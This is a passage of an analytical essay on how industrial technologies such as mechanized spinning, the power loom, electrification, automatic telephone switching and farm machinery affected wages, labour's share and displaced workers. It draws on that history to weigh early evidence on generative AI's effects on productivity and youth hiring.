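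Allen rejects Clark's estimates of both wages and output. In *Pessimism preserved*, he combined the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. On output, he argues that Clark overestimated national income in 1801, which makes later growth look too slow. Clark had inferred property income partly from rents on new leases, which were much higher than rents on existing leases during the wartime inflation. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts, who disagrees with Allen about labour's share, also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data.

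Most wage series are based on labourers' daily wages, so turning them into annual incomes requires a guess about the number of days worked, which historians have often assumed was 250. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the guess by collecting 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. They added the value of board and lodging, then calculated how many days a day labourer would have had to work to earn as much. This number rose from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

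Crafts reports that their series shows annual incomes rising by 35% between 1780 and 1840. Some of that rise comes from extra work. A man who goes from 250 to 300 days at the same daily wage earns 20% more but loses fifty days off. Working more days also raises output per worker, so part of the 38% rise in Crafts's figures may reflect extra work rather than better techniques. The method also assumes that men could choose freely between daily and yearly hiring. If a day labourer could find only 200 days of work, the series overstates his income.

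Men's wages are an incomplete guide to family income. Hand spinning at home had mostly been women's work, and machines destroyed it. Suppose a husband earned 10 shillings a week and his wife earned 3 by spinning. If his real wage rose by 12% and her earnings fell to 1 shilling, the family would be about 6% poorer. Children's factory wages made up some of the loss in some families, though few people would count child labour as a simple gain.

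Feinstein estimated family living standards by including women's earnings and allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found an improvement of less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to his abstract as reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. This is far smaller than the improvement in any of the series for individual men. His estimate covers families in which each wage often had to support more children than before.

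### Forest workers in Prussia

National averages can't separate industry's effect on wages from other influences. *Industrialization and the Return to Labor* (Becker and Hornung, 2025) compares places within Prussia, where industry took off around 1850. It uses the wages of seasonal labourers in 667 state forests, recorded by decade from 1800 to 1879. Forestry was not industrializing, but its labourers could leave for a mine or a factory, so their wages had to roughly match what unskilled men could earn nearby.

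Becker and Hornung measured industrialization by each forest's distance from rock of the age that contains hard coal. The location of this rock did not depend on wages, whereas mine owners could have chosen sites with cheap labour. Becker and Hornung then compared how wages changed after 1850 in forests near the rock and in forests farther away, allowing for local prices and geography.

Before 1850, nearness to coal made no clear difference to wages. Afterwards, wages within 30 km of coal rose by about 11% relative to wages elsewhere, and records for ordinary day labourers show the gap still widening in 1914. Districts just outside the coal areas showed no sign of losing out. About 3,000 household accounts from across the German Empire suggest that unskilled and low-skilled workers gained most. Their incomes were roughly 17% higher for each standard deviation closer to coal, while highly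 skilled workers earned almost no more near coal than far from it.

Steam engines seem to have been the main reason coal affected wages. When Becker and Hornung allowed for the growth of steam power per person, the estimated effect of coal on wages fell by about 44%. Allowing for the growth of low-skilled jobs outside farming reduced it by about a quarter. Because these changes happened together, the two figures can't be added, and neither is a precise measure of how much each change contributed.

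The Prussian results count against the idea that industry as such held wages down. Average real wages in the Prussian forests were largely flat until the 1860s, but early on there was little industry to raise them. The study does not measure profits, so wages near coal could have risen while labour's share fell. Like the comparisons of American counties, it also shows only relative gains. It covers steam and coal, which created heavy demand for unskilled men. British textile machinery in 1800 may have been worse for workers, and handloom weavers certainly had a very different experience.

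### What remains of Engels' pause

Workers' purchasing power did stall. In the series Crafts uses, consumption earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830, then by 11% in the 1830s and 17% in the 1840s. Early industrial Britain therefore comes close to failing the absolute test for a generation, and its record looks worse if people were also working longer.

The large transfer from wages to profits is much less certain. Britain may well have passed the relative test, as far as labour's share of income can measure it, because capital's share grew at the expense of land's.

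Each account of the pause in wage growth suggests a different policy. If Allen is right, redistributing profits early reduces investment and prolongs the shortage of capital. Moving £100 from capitalists to workers who save nothing cuts investment by about £20, while taking it from landlords cuts investment by £14. Borrowing abroad, or public investment in housing and drains, would have shortened the pause with less hardship for workers.

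If Crafts is right, cheaper food would have helped workers more than a larger share of industrial income. With the same product wages and no fall in the relative price of output, their purchasing power would have risen by 44% by 1840 instead of 21%. This supports a policy of peace and free trade in grain. It also suggests spreading new techniques faster, since productivity grew so slowly. Clark's account gives a government little reason to redistribute. None of the three accounts establishes how much the legal ban on unions, in force until 1824, held down wages.

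Atkinson (2025) cites Crafts's research to argue that pessimists about AI have misread history and that governments shouldn't slow AI down. His blog post, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, was published by a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. He is right that the evidence for a collapse in labour's share is poor. But Crafts's figures give little support to his suggestion that the average worker did not have to wait fifty years for higher wages. They show real earnings only 12% higher after fifty years and 14% higher after sixty.

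Workers can therefore gain little from a stable labour share if the things they need become more expensive. Housing is the most likely modern equivalent of bread. If AI makes software and legal advice cheap while rents keep rising, pay could keep pace with productivity in the national accounts, yet a family that spends two-fifths of its income on housing could afford little more than before.

### Productivity, pay and labour's share today

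American productivity growth has picked up somewhat. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming was about 2% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with average growth of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Average hourly earnings rose about 1% faster than consumer prices during 2025. Labour's share of output in the same businesses averaged more than 60% in the second half of the twentieth century, but was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

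These figures look a little like Allen's first stage, with output rising faster than pay and companies investing heavily. But labour's share began to fall around 2000, and most of the decline came before companies used generative AI. Economists have blamed trade, earlier automation, the growth of very profitable firms and changes in how statisticians measure income.

Other countries show no common break in trend either. The International Labour Organization estimates that labour's share of world income fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, to 52.4%, with about 40% of the fall in the pandemic years. It also estimates that global real wages grew by 1.8% in 2023. In about half of OECD countries, most of which are rich, real wages in early 2025 were still below their early 2021 level because prices had jumped in 2022. Output per worker in the euro area fell in 2023 and barely grew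 in 2024, although European firms could buy much the same AI models as American firms.

AI has affected American output through spending. Building data centres adds demand for construction and equipment, which can raise GDP even if AI has not yet raised productivity in offices. National statistics don't separate out AI's contribution to productivity, pay or labour's share of income, so there is no good basis yet for attributing recent changes in them to AI.

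AI could raise productivity without the effect being easy to see in national figures. Suppose firms that use AI produce a third of national output, and AI has raised their productivity by 3% over two years. National productivity growth would then be half a percentage point a year higher, but it often changes by more than that from one year to the next. The same gain would be far easier to detect by comparing industries that use a lot of AI with industries that use little, much as Becker and Hornung compared forests near coal with forests far from it. But it is hard to find an equivalent of distance from coal, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may have been growing faster anyway.

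## Workers: which tasks the machines took

National averages can stay flat while one trade prospers and another collapses. To explain such differences, economists divide production into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Making and selling one involves design, chip-making, assembly, quality control and transport, and a firm can assign the assembly to craft workers, unskilled workers or robots.

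### The task model

In its simplest form, the model assumes that the same amount of money goes to every task and that whoever does the task, a worker or the owner of a machine, receives it. Labour's share of income then equals its share of tasks. With prices left aside, the wage identity becomes

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

If output per worker is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, the wage is 60. If machines take over tasks and cut labour's share to 50%, the wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%. New tasks counter this displacement by raising labour's share again, which *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls reinstatement.

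| Stage | Labour's share of tasks | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| After automation | 50% | 110 | 55 |
| After new tasks appear | 57% | 114 | 65 |

Automation alone lowers the wage by 8% here. Adding new tasks raises it to 8% above its starting level, even though people still do a smaller share of the work than at the start.

If machines take over a tenth of all tasks and do them for 10% less than workers, total costs fall by only about 1%. The effect on wages depends on how easily firms can get more machines. If machine prices stay the same as demand grows, competition for workers raises the wage by about 2%. Output per worker also grows by more than 20%, even though the machines are only slightly cheaper than people, because each worker has much more equipment. If the rush to automate makes machines 5% more expensive, the wage falls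 by about 3% instead. The second case is closer to Allen's account of early industrial Britain, where capital was scarce.

These calculations treat all workers as alike, but machines take tasks from particular groups, who can lose even when the average wage rises. Acemoglu and colleagues compared how 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, fared between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67 to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups.

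This strongly supports the model's account of which groups gained relative to others. Like the comparisons of American counties, it doesn't show whether any group became poorer in absolute terms. New tasks may also appear where demand for a group's work was already growing. Restrepo, one of the model's main developers, surveyed the wider research and found broad support for the predictions about displacement, though he called that support qualitative.

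The model also separates new tasks from tools that speed up old ones. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if customers want only a few more holes, employers need fewer hours of drilling, and drillers' pay can fall. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to the common assumption that a technology raises wages because it "augments" workers.

### Handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn made cloth cheaper, and customers abroad bought far more of it. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports by value in 1784–86 to 42% in 1814–16. Every extra yard still needed a person at a handloom, so demand for weavers grew. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and many former spinners took it up. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

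Economists who had watched this happen concluded that machinery was harmless to workers. David Ricardo, one of the founders of the subject, told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work admitting that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles persuaded him, though they have no direct proof. They give these figures, which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910:

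| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Handloom pay, shillings a week | Factory pay, shillings a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 6.3 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – |

Between 1806 and 1820, a handloom weaver's pay fell by 59%, from twice a factory worker's pay to a fifth below it. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, puts the 1820 gap at 25%, but that is how much more the factory worker earned than the weaver. Family accounts from near Colne in Lancashire show that, after paying for loom repairs and similar costs, a weaving family of six had about 47 shillings a week to live on in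 1814, 18 in 1820 and 8 in 1833.

Weavers were paid by the piece and worked longer as rates fell, so their hourly earnings fell more than their weekly pay. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament and had reason to exaggerate. But people with no sympathy for them described the same decline, and no plausible correction for exaggeration would remove it.

The power loom's part in the early decline is less certain. According to the MIT summary, weavers' wages collapsed because the loom spread between 1800 and 1820. Yet in 1820 only 11,000 people wove in factories, while 240,000 still worked at handlooms. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. Even at that rate, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 would have replaced only about 106,000 handlooms, and the earlier models were much slower.

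Much of the fall in weavers' pay before 1820 therefore probably came from more people entering the trade. The number of weavers grew by 30% after 1806, and a trade that almost anyone could enter was unlikely to keep paying twice the factory wage. Weavers had been scarce because their work complemented the new machines, but the scarcity ended as more people learned to weave.

After 1820 the power loom became a much bigger threat to handloom weavers. One boy minding two power looms could eventually produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Merchants would not pay a handloom weaver much more for a piece of cloth than a factory charged, so each improvement in the power loom lowered the most a handloom weaver could earn.

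Historians disagree about why so many weavers stayed at the handloom. David Landes stressed that they were unwilling to give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. At home a weaver chose his own hours and the whole family could work together, with children winding bobbins and a wife taking turns at the loom. E. P. Thompson described going into the mill as a loss of status. But there were also very few factory jobs. Cotton factories added 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, while the handloom trade added 56,000, and factory owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

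The lack of jobs explains the years before 1820 well but the 1820s less well, because factories added about 60,000 workers in that decade and the number of handloom weavers hardly changed. Pride, family life and employers' reluctance to hire grown men probably mattered more then. Between 1833 and 1850 factory employment grew by another 123,000, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 213,000 to 40,000.

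Few new tasks appeared in these decades to make up for the ones weavers lost. Power looms needed people to mind and repair them, but far fewer than had worked at handlooms. Acemoglu and Johnson say new tasks became widespread in about 1850, when railways and heavy industry needed many more people for design, maintenance and clerical work. Wages then grew much faster, though unions and voters were also gaining power.

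### Electrified factories

Steam-powered factories created a good deal of badly paid work, such as shoveling coal and carrying half-finished goods from one machine to the next. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2025), in *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820–1940*, used a government study from 1899 that compared making the same article by hand and by machine. Across 496 articles, the spread of pay among workers was about twice as wide in mechanized factories as in hand production. Splitting the work into many specialized jobs explained roughly 70% of the difference, and powered machinery explained the rest.

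Electricity removed many of those jobs by letting owners rearrange their machines. The savings could be large, because moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron cites.

Damron followed North Carolina cotton mills over time and found that output per worker rose by about 10% in those that electrified, relative to those that didn't. The highest daily wage rose by 4.5% for men and, for women, by 3.5% according to Damron's text or 3.1% according to the results table. The lowest wages did not change for either sex. Because the best-paid women gained too, the rise in top wages was not simply the result of mills hiring a few well-paid electricians. But part of the extra output may have come from harder work. Electrified mills had about 7% more spindles per worker, and textile workers in the 1920s complained that their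 employers made them mind too many machines.

The mills did not report their total wage bills, so Damron turned to factories in other industries to study average pay and labour's share. His text says that electrified plants there paid about 16% more and produced over 30% more per worker. The results tables give a wider range, depending on which plants he compared (converted here to percentages):

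| Comparison | Average pay | Output per worker | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrified and other plants in the same industry and year | +48% | +72% | −3.7 points |
| The same, allowing for capital, power, size and share of women | +30% | +48% | −2.5 points |
| The same plants over time | +17% | +25% | −1.7 points |

The estimates that follow the same plants over time are the most believable, because well-run plants may have both paid more and electrified sooner, which would distort comparisons between different plants. In those estimates, the fall in labour's share is too small to distinguish from zero. They may understate the full effect of electrification, because old buildings could not make the best use of electric motors and the estimates leave out gains from building new plants. In all three comparisons, pay rose, but output per worker rose more. In the task model's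 terms, electrification raised productivity enough to raise pay, which the early power loom did not.

### Narrower gaps in Massachusetts

Massachusetts seems to have had the opposite experience. Atack and colleagues traced wage inequality among the state's production workers from 1890 to 1938, using state government records of how many factory workers fell in each pay bracket. The ratio of the median wage to the wage at the 10th percentile fell by about 20%. The gap between well-paid workers and the median narrowed by only about half as much.

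To see whether electricity was responsible, they compared 41 industries in 1895 and 1920. The gap between the median and the bottom narrowed most in the industries that added the most electric power per worker. Based on that relationship, the average increase in electric power accounts for 80% of the narrowing.

The 80% figure is a very rough estimate. It is based on only 41 industries, and its margin of error runs from about a third of the narrowing to more than all of it. Immigration also fell during the war, within those 25 years. If the industries that had relied most on cheap immigrant labour also electrified fastest, the labour shortage caused some of the effect attributed to electricity.

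The results from both states can be right because they measure different gaps. A hypothetical mill has 100 workers: 20 labourers who carry materials for $8 a week, 60 machine operatives on $12 and 20 skilled workers on $18. After electrification the mill needs only 5 labourers but 75 operatives, and skilled pay rises by 4.5% to $18.80. The lowest wage is still $8, so the gap between the highest and lowest wages has widened, as it did in Damron's mills. But the worker a tenth of the way up from the bottom now earns $12 instead of $8, the same as the median, so by the Massachusetts measure there is no longer any inequality in the lower half.

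Average pay in this mill rises by 6%, although the operatives and labourers who keep their jobs get no raise. A rise in average pay in electrified plants is therefore weak evidence that the lowest-paid gained. Some labourers may have become operatives, and others may have lost their jobs to better-qualified newcomers. Damron's data include the highest and lowest wages in each mill but not how many people earned them, so they can't confirm that the low-paid jobs disappeared.

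Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, studied the content of jobs instead of wages. A 1949 government dictionary of occupations rated how much strength, dexterity and clerical skill each occupation needed. Gray used such ratings to calculate the average mix of tasks in each American state's factories from 1880 to 1940, then compared states that electrified at different speeds. Electrification went with more clerical, planning and managerial work and less of the dexterous work typical of craftsmen, who were in the middle of the skill range. Strength became relatively more important. In Illinois, for example, the average manufacturing worker went from a craftsman's level of skill in 1880 to a machine operative's in 1940, according to Gray's 2012 slides of the same title.

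The Massachusetts records leave out office staff, so they could not have shown the growth Gray found at the top. Gray points out that a loss of craft jobs would narrow pay gaps among production workers. Fiszbein and colleagues also found that large electrified firms cut mid-skilled jobs.

Atack and colleagues explain the narrowing by the loss of heavy, badly paid work, which is hard to reconcile with Gray's finding that strength became more important relative to dexterity. Factories may have replaced both labourers and craftsmen with semi-skilled operatives, whose work took some strength but little craft. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it on the same factories.

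### Who gains within an occupation from AI

In most early studies of generative AI, the weaker workers in an occupation gained most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned a writing task to 453 professionals and gave half of them ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40%, raised the quality of their work by 18% and narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers.

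Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a different result when they offered small-business owners in Kenya advice from an AI model (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse. A support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to judge which advice to follow. AI may therefore help the less skilled most when the task is narrow, and the more skilled when using it takes judgement. All three studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the effects is out of date.

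The studies of support agents and writers measured output, not pay. If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour and customers don't call more often, the company needs 13% fewer hours of agents' time. And if a beginner with the AI assistant does almost as well as a veteran, the company has less reason to pay extra for experience.

### Young workers' jobs

If AI helps beginners most, employers might hire more of them. The experiments can't show whether this would happen, because the people given AI already had the work. An employer can instead give AI to a senior employee, who then does the junior employee's tasks as well.

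Studies from three countries in 2026 reached different conclusions about AI's effect on young workers. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

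The French and American results conflict less than they appear to. Employers in an occupation with 1,000 workers might hire 100 young people a year. If they hire 80 instead, young applicants will notice at once, but total employment falls by only 2%, or not at all if 20 fewer people leave. An early effect would show up in hiring, which young people depend on more than anyone else.

The Canadian result raises a more serious doubt, because AI can hardly explain a fall in hiring for jobs it doesn't affect. High interest rates or a weak economy could have reduced youth hiring everywhere, so AI's effect has to be estimated from the difference between exposed jobs and the others. If youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in the others, AI could account for about 5 percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs. Even that might be too much, because programming is among the most exposed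 jobs, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in 2021 and 2022. The studies fit a limited effect on entry-level hiring in some occupations much better than a general loss of work.

### Whether new tasks will stay human

New tasks used to give people work for a long time because each machine could do only a few things. A power loom couldn't repair itself or keep the mill's accounts. Telephone exchanges created work for operators, and engineers needed decades to replace most of them with automatic switches. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in specialities that have appeared since 1940.

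A general-purpose AI model may be able to learn a new task once people have produced enough examples of it. Writing instructions for chatbots looked like a new profession in 2023, but models soon learned to write instructions for other models. Programmers who moved from writing code to checking AI's code now use AI for much of the checking too.

The time it takes to automate a new task matters as much as the number of new tasks. If new tasks equal to 1% of all work appear each year and each is automated after 40 years, the new tasks that people still do will eventually account for 40% of all work. If each is automated after only five years, they will account for 5%, and new tasks would have to appear eight times as fast to reach 40%. The model's prediction that new tasks raise wages is therefore reliable only for tasks that people keep doing.

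People may keep doing some tasks whatever AI can do. A patient may want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor, and the law may require a person to sign off a building's design. People could also keep other tasks because computing is scarce and developers use it for more valuable work, but that scarcity would protect their work more than their pay. If a model can review a contract for $5 and the client doesn't care who does it, a person can't charge much more than $5 for a review of the same quality. As AI gets cheaper, buyers benefit, but the most a person can charge for the same work falls, just as it did for weavers when power looms improved.

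Acemoglu and Johnson argue that developers can choose to create new tasks, for example by building AI that gives people better information for solving problems. In 2024 they thought companies were mainly using AI to automate work. Their proposal is most convincing for jobs that also involve manual work, such as nursing or electrical repair. It is less convincing for office work, where a system that helps someone solve a problem can also record how they solved it, and a developer can train the next model on that record.

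Checking AI's work is one of the most common new tasks so far. It takes experience, which people have usually gained by doing simpler work first. If employers stop hiring beginners for that simpler work, fewer people will be able to do the checking in ten years.

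## Displaced workers: whether other jobs were within reach

Workers displaced by machines usually have more to lose than people who haven't started work. Part of an experienced worker's pay rewards skills that only one trade uses, and that part disappears with the trade. Retraining or moving house costs much the same at any age, but an older worker has fewer years to earn the money back. Suppose a course costs $20,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises annual pay by $2,000. A 25-year-old who works until 65 gets back about $80,000, while a 57-year-old gets back $16,000 and would be better off not enrolling. A school-leaver has no trade skills to lose and can choose a different trade from the start, if one is hiring.

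### Telephone operators

American telephone exchanges offer an unusually clear test of whether displaced workers could find other jobs, because automatic switching did one job and arrived in each town on a known day. Before that, an operator connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators for a telephone company. The work grew faster than the network, since the tenth subscriber added nine possible connections and the ten-thousandth added 9,999. AT&T, the dominant company, began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917. Once an exchange was automated, customers dialled local calls themselves and needed an operator only for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

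Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and local newspapers to date the switch in 261 towns and small cities before 1940, and compared them with about 2,600 that had not yet switched. Bigger places generally switched earlier, so the comparison adjusts for population. Otherwise, the timing was often haphazard. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%.

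To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women who changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, and compared each with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in a town that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. About a third of those who would otherwise have stayed in the job had lost it. Women over 25 did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs lost in that age group. Former operators who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

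Feigenbaum and Gross write that these women's occupational pay fell by 5% while that of operators elsewhere rose by 8%. Their results table supports a difference of only about 5% between the two groups. Even that figure is rough, because the census didn't record pay until 1940 and they had to use the typical pay of each woman's occupation. A government survey from the period found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had found work elsewhere (often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay), and 27 were in neither group.

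Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. The table shows how the jobs of those in work changed, in percentage points:

| Job | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |

The older group mostly moved into office work that paid about as well as the switchboard. The youngest more often became waitresses, which paid less, and their gain in secretarial jobs is too small to distinguish from zero. The proportion of young women with a job did not fall. That result is imprecise, because its margin of error (about 0.8 percentage points either way) is larger than the job loss caused by the switch (0.66 points), but the growth in other occupations makes it believable.

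Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs that these women had found work only by accepting lower wages or pushing other people out, and found none, though their wage data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new work for young women once the telephone companies stopped hiring them, which fits the task model's account of new work.

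The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression. It therefore depended on whether other local employers wanted the same kind of worker, and that demand had little to do with the telephone industry.

High turnover also helped limit dismissals. Up to 40% of telephone operators left each year, and an exchange needed two or three years to prepare for dialling. At the 40% rate, a company that stopped hiring three years ahead could have cut 100 operators to about 22 without dismissing anyone. Women who had planned a career as operators lost the most.

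### Tractors and cotton pickers

It is harder to tell on farms whether a machine displaced workers or replaced workers who were already leaving. Suppose a machine can harvest a bale of cotton for $30 and hand pickers will do it for $25. If factories start paying more, pickers may demand $35, and the farmer buys the machine because the workers are leaving. If the machine's cost instead drops to $20, pickers have to accept lower pay or leave. The farm can end up with a machine and no pickers in both cases, but the machine has made the pickers poorer only in the second.

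In *The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper* (1967), the economist Richard Day described how new farm technology displaced sharecroppers in the American South in two stages. Sharecroppers were families who worked a plot all year for part of the crop. Tractors took over the ploughing first, so landowners needed many workers only for weeding and picking, and it became cheaper to hire them by the day than to keep families on the land. Mechanical pickers and weedkillers then removed most of the day work too.

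Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev put more weight on the pull of other jobs. In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), they estimated that higher wages outside farming explained about four-fifths of the decline in hand picking between 1930 and 1964, and cheaper machine harvesting explained the rest. Evidence from the Mississippi flood of 1927 suggests that farms can mechanize because workers have left. The flood drove many Black families out of the flooded counties for good. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014) that landowners there later mechanized more than landowners in similar counties that had stayed dry.

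The four-fifths figure is an average over more than thirty years, and workers' chances of finding other jobs depended heavily on when they left. During the 1930s the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them dismissed sharecroppers and bought tractors. Few factories were hiring then. A family that left the same farm in 1943 could find war work in Detroit or Los Angeles, although employers and landlords there also discriminated against Black migrants. We can also learn little from the average about people who could not easily leave, such as older pickers with little schooling.

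### The tomato harvester

The gains from California's tomato harvester were large enough to compensate the people who lost out, but they were not compensated. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California developed the machine together with a tomato tough enough for machine picking. Growers had little interest in it while they could hire Mexican workers under the bracero programme, which the United States ended in 1964. Machines picked less than 5% of the state's canning tomatoes that year and about 95% in 1968.

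In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that the return on the research was roughly 1,000% before counting the pickers' losses. The return would still have been very good if the pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. But nobody compensated them, so Schmitz and Seckler declined to conclude that society as a whole was better off.

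Economists often approve a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If growers and buyers gain $100 from a picking machine and pickers lose $30, the machine passes this test because the winners could pay the pickers $30 and keep $70. If they don't pay, the test shows only that the winners gained more dollars than the pickers lost, and it counts a dollar lost by a farm labourer as equal to a dollar gained by a cannery. Passing the test is a good argument for building the machine, but it supports compensating the pickers equally well.

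Ending the bracero programme did little for the American farmworkers it was meant to help. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that after the programme ended, farm wages rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on braceros than in states that had not. Where a machine was available, growers bought it instead of raising pay.

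### From farms to factories, or back to the farm

Electricity created many of the factory jobs that men leaving American farms could take. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) measured this by following the spread of high-voltage power lines between 1910 and 1940. Because power companies built lines where they expected customers, the study used how well each county's terrain suited hydroelectric dams to predict where lines would go.

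In the average county, electrification raised the proportion of working men who were machine operatives by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the proportion who were farmers by 2.9. If the county results hold for the whole country, electricity explains about 54% of the national rise in operatives and 26% of the decline in farmers. Tractors and other causes could explain the rest of the decline in farmers. These national estimates also assume that factories near new power lines didn't take work from factories elsewhere.

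The new factory jobs suited displaced workers because they could learn one station on an electrified factory floor fairly quickly. Most of the shift also took place within regions, so many men could change occupation without moving far. Timing also helped, because factories got cheap power before farms did. Only a third of farms had electricity by 1940. When electricity reached the rest, it made farm life more comfortable and slowed the movement off the land.

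The Green Revolution had the opposite effect in India. Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, compared districts by how well their soil and climate suited the new seeds. In the better-suited districts, farm wages and farm employment rose, while towns and manufacturing employment grew more slowly.

Trade explains much of this. As in Renkow's open market, a bigger harvest hardly lowers the price of grain in a district that sells to the rest of India. Farming then pays better, and factories have to compete with it for workers. Consistent with this, Moscona found that manufacturing slowed more in districts where more people had worked in trade and commerce in 1961.

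This benefited labourers in the 1970s, because the work was close by and paid more. But a district that stays with farming may offer its next generation fewer good jobs, because factory workers learn skills and develop suppliers that make further factories more productive. Moscona found that higher farm productivity raised national income in the quarter of countries that traded least and lowered it in those most open to trade.

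That last result is in dispute. *Two blades of grass* finds that the new varieties raised national incomes, but Moscona argues that its estimate may reflect countries adopting the seeds because they were already doing well. The evidence from Indian districts is more convincing than either set of national results, though it shows only how districts grew relative to one another.

### Schooling as a way out

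The young women who became typists instead of operators needed to spell, file and do arithmetic, and many had learned these skills in high school. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe how high schools expanded in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). The share of American 18-year-olds who graduated from high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half by 1940. Women born in 1890 averaged just over eight years of schooling, and those born in 1925 averaged nearly eleven.

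High schools taught skills that many employers could use, whereas an operator's knowledge of a particular switchboard was useless after the change to dialling. Local taxpayers had begun building the schools before the machines arrived, but operators who were 30 in 1920 had mostly missed them. Schooling is therefore a plausible reason why the second generation escaped, but the telephone research doesn't test it directly. The switch to dialling had no measurable effect on how many girls stayed at school, and much of the adjustment came through waitressing, which didn't require a diploma.

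*Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (1996), by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, shows that the new seeds made schooling more valuable in India. Where the seeds did well, farmers with primary education profited more than others because they were better at working out how to use them. Families in those areas responded by sending more children to school.

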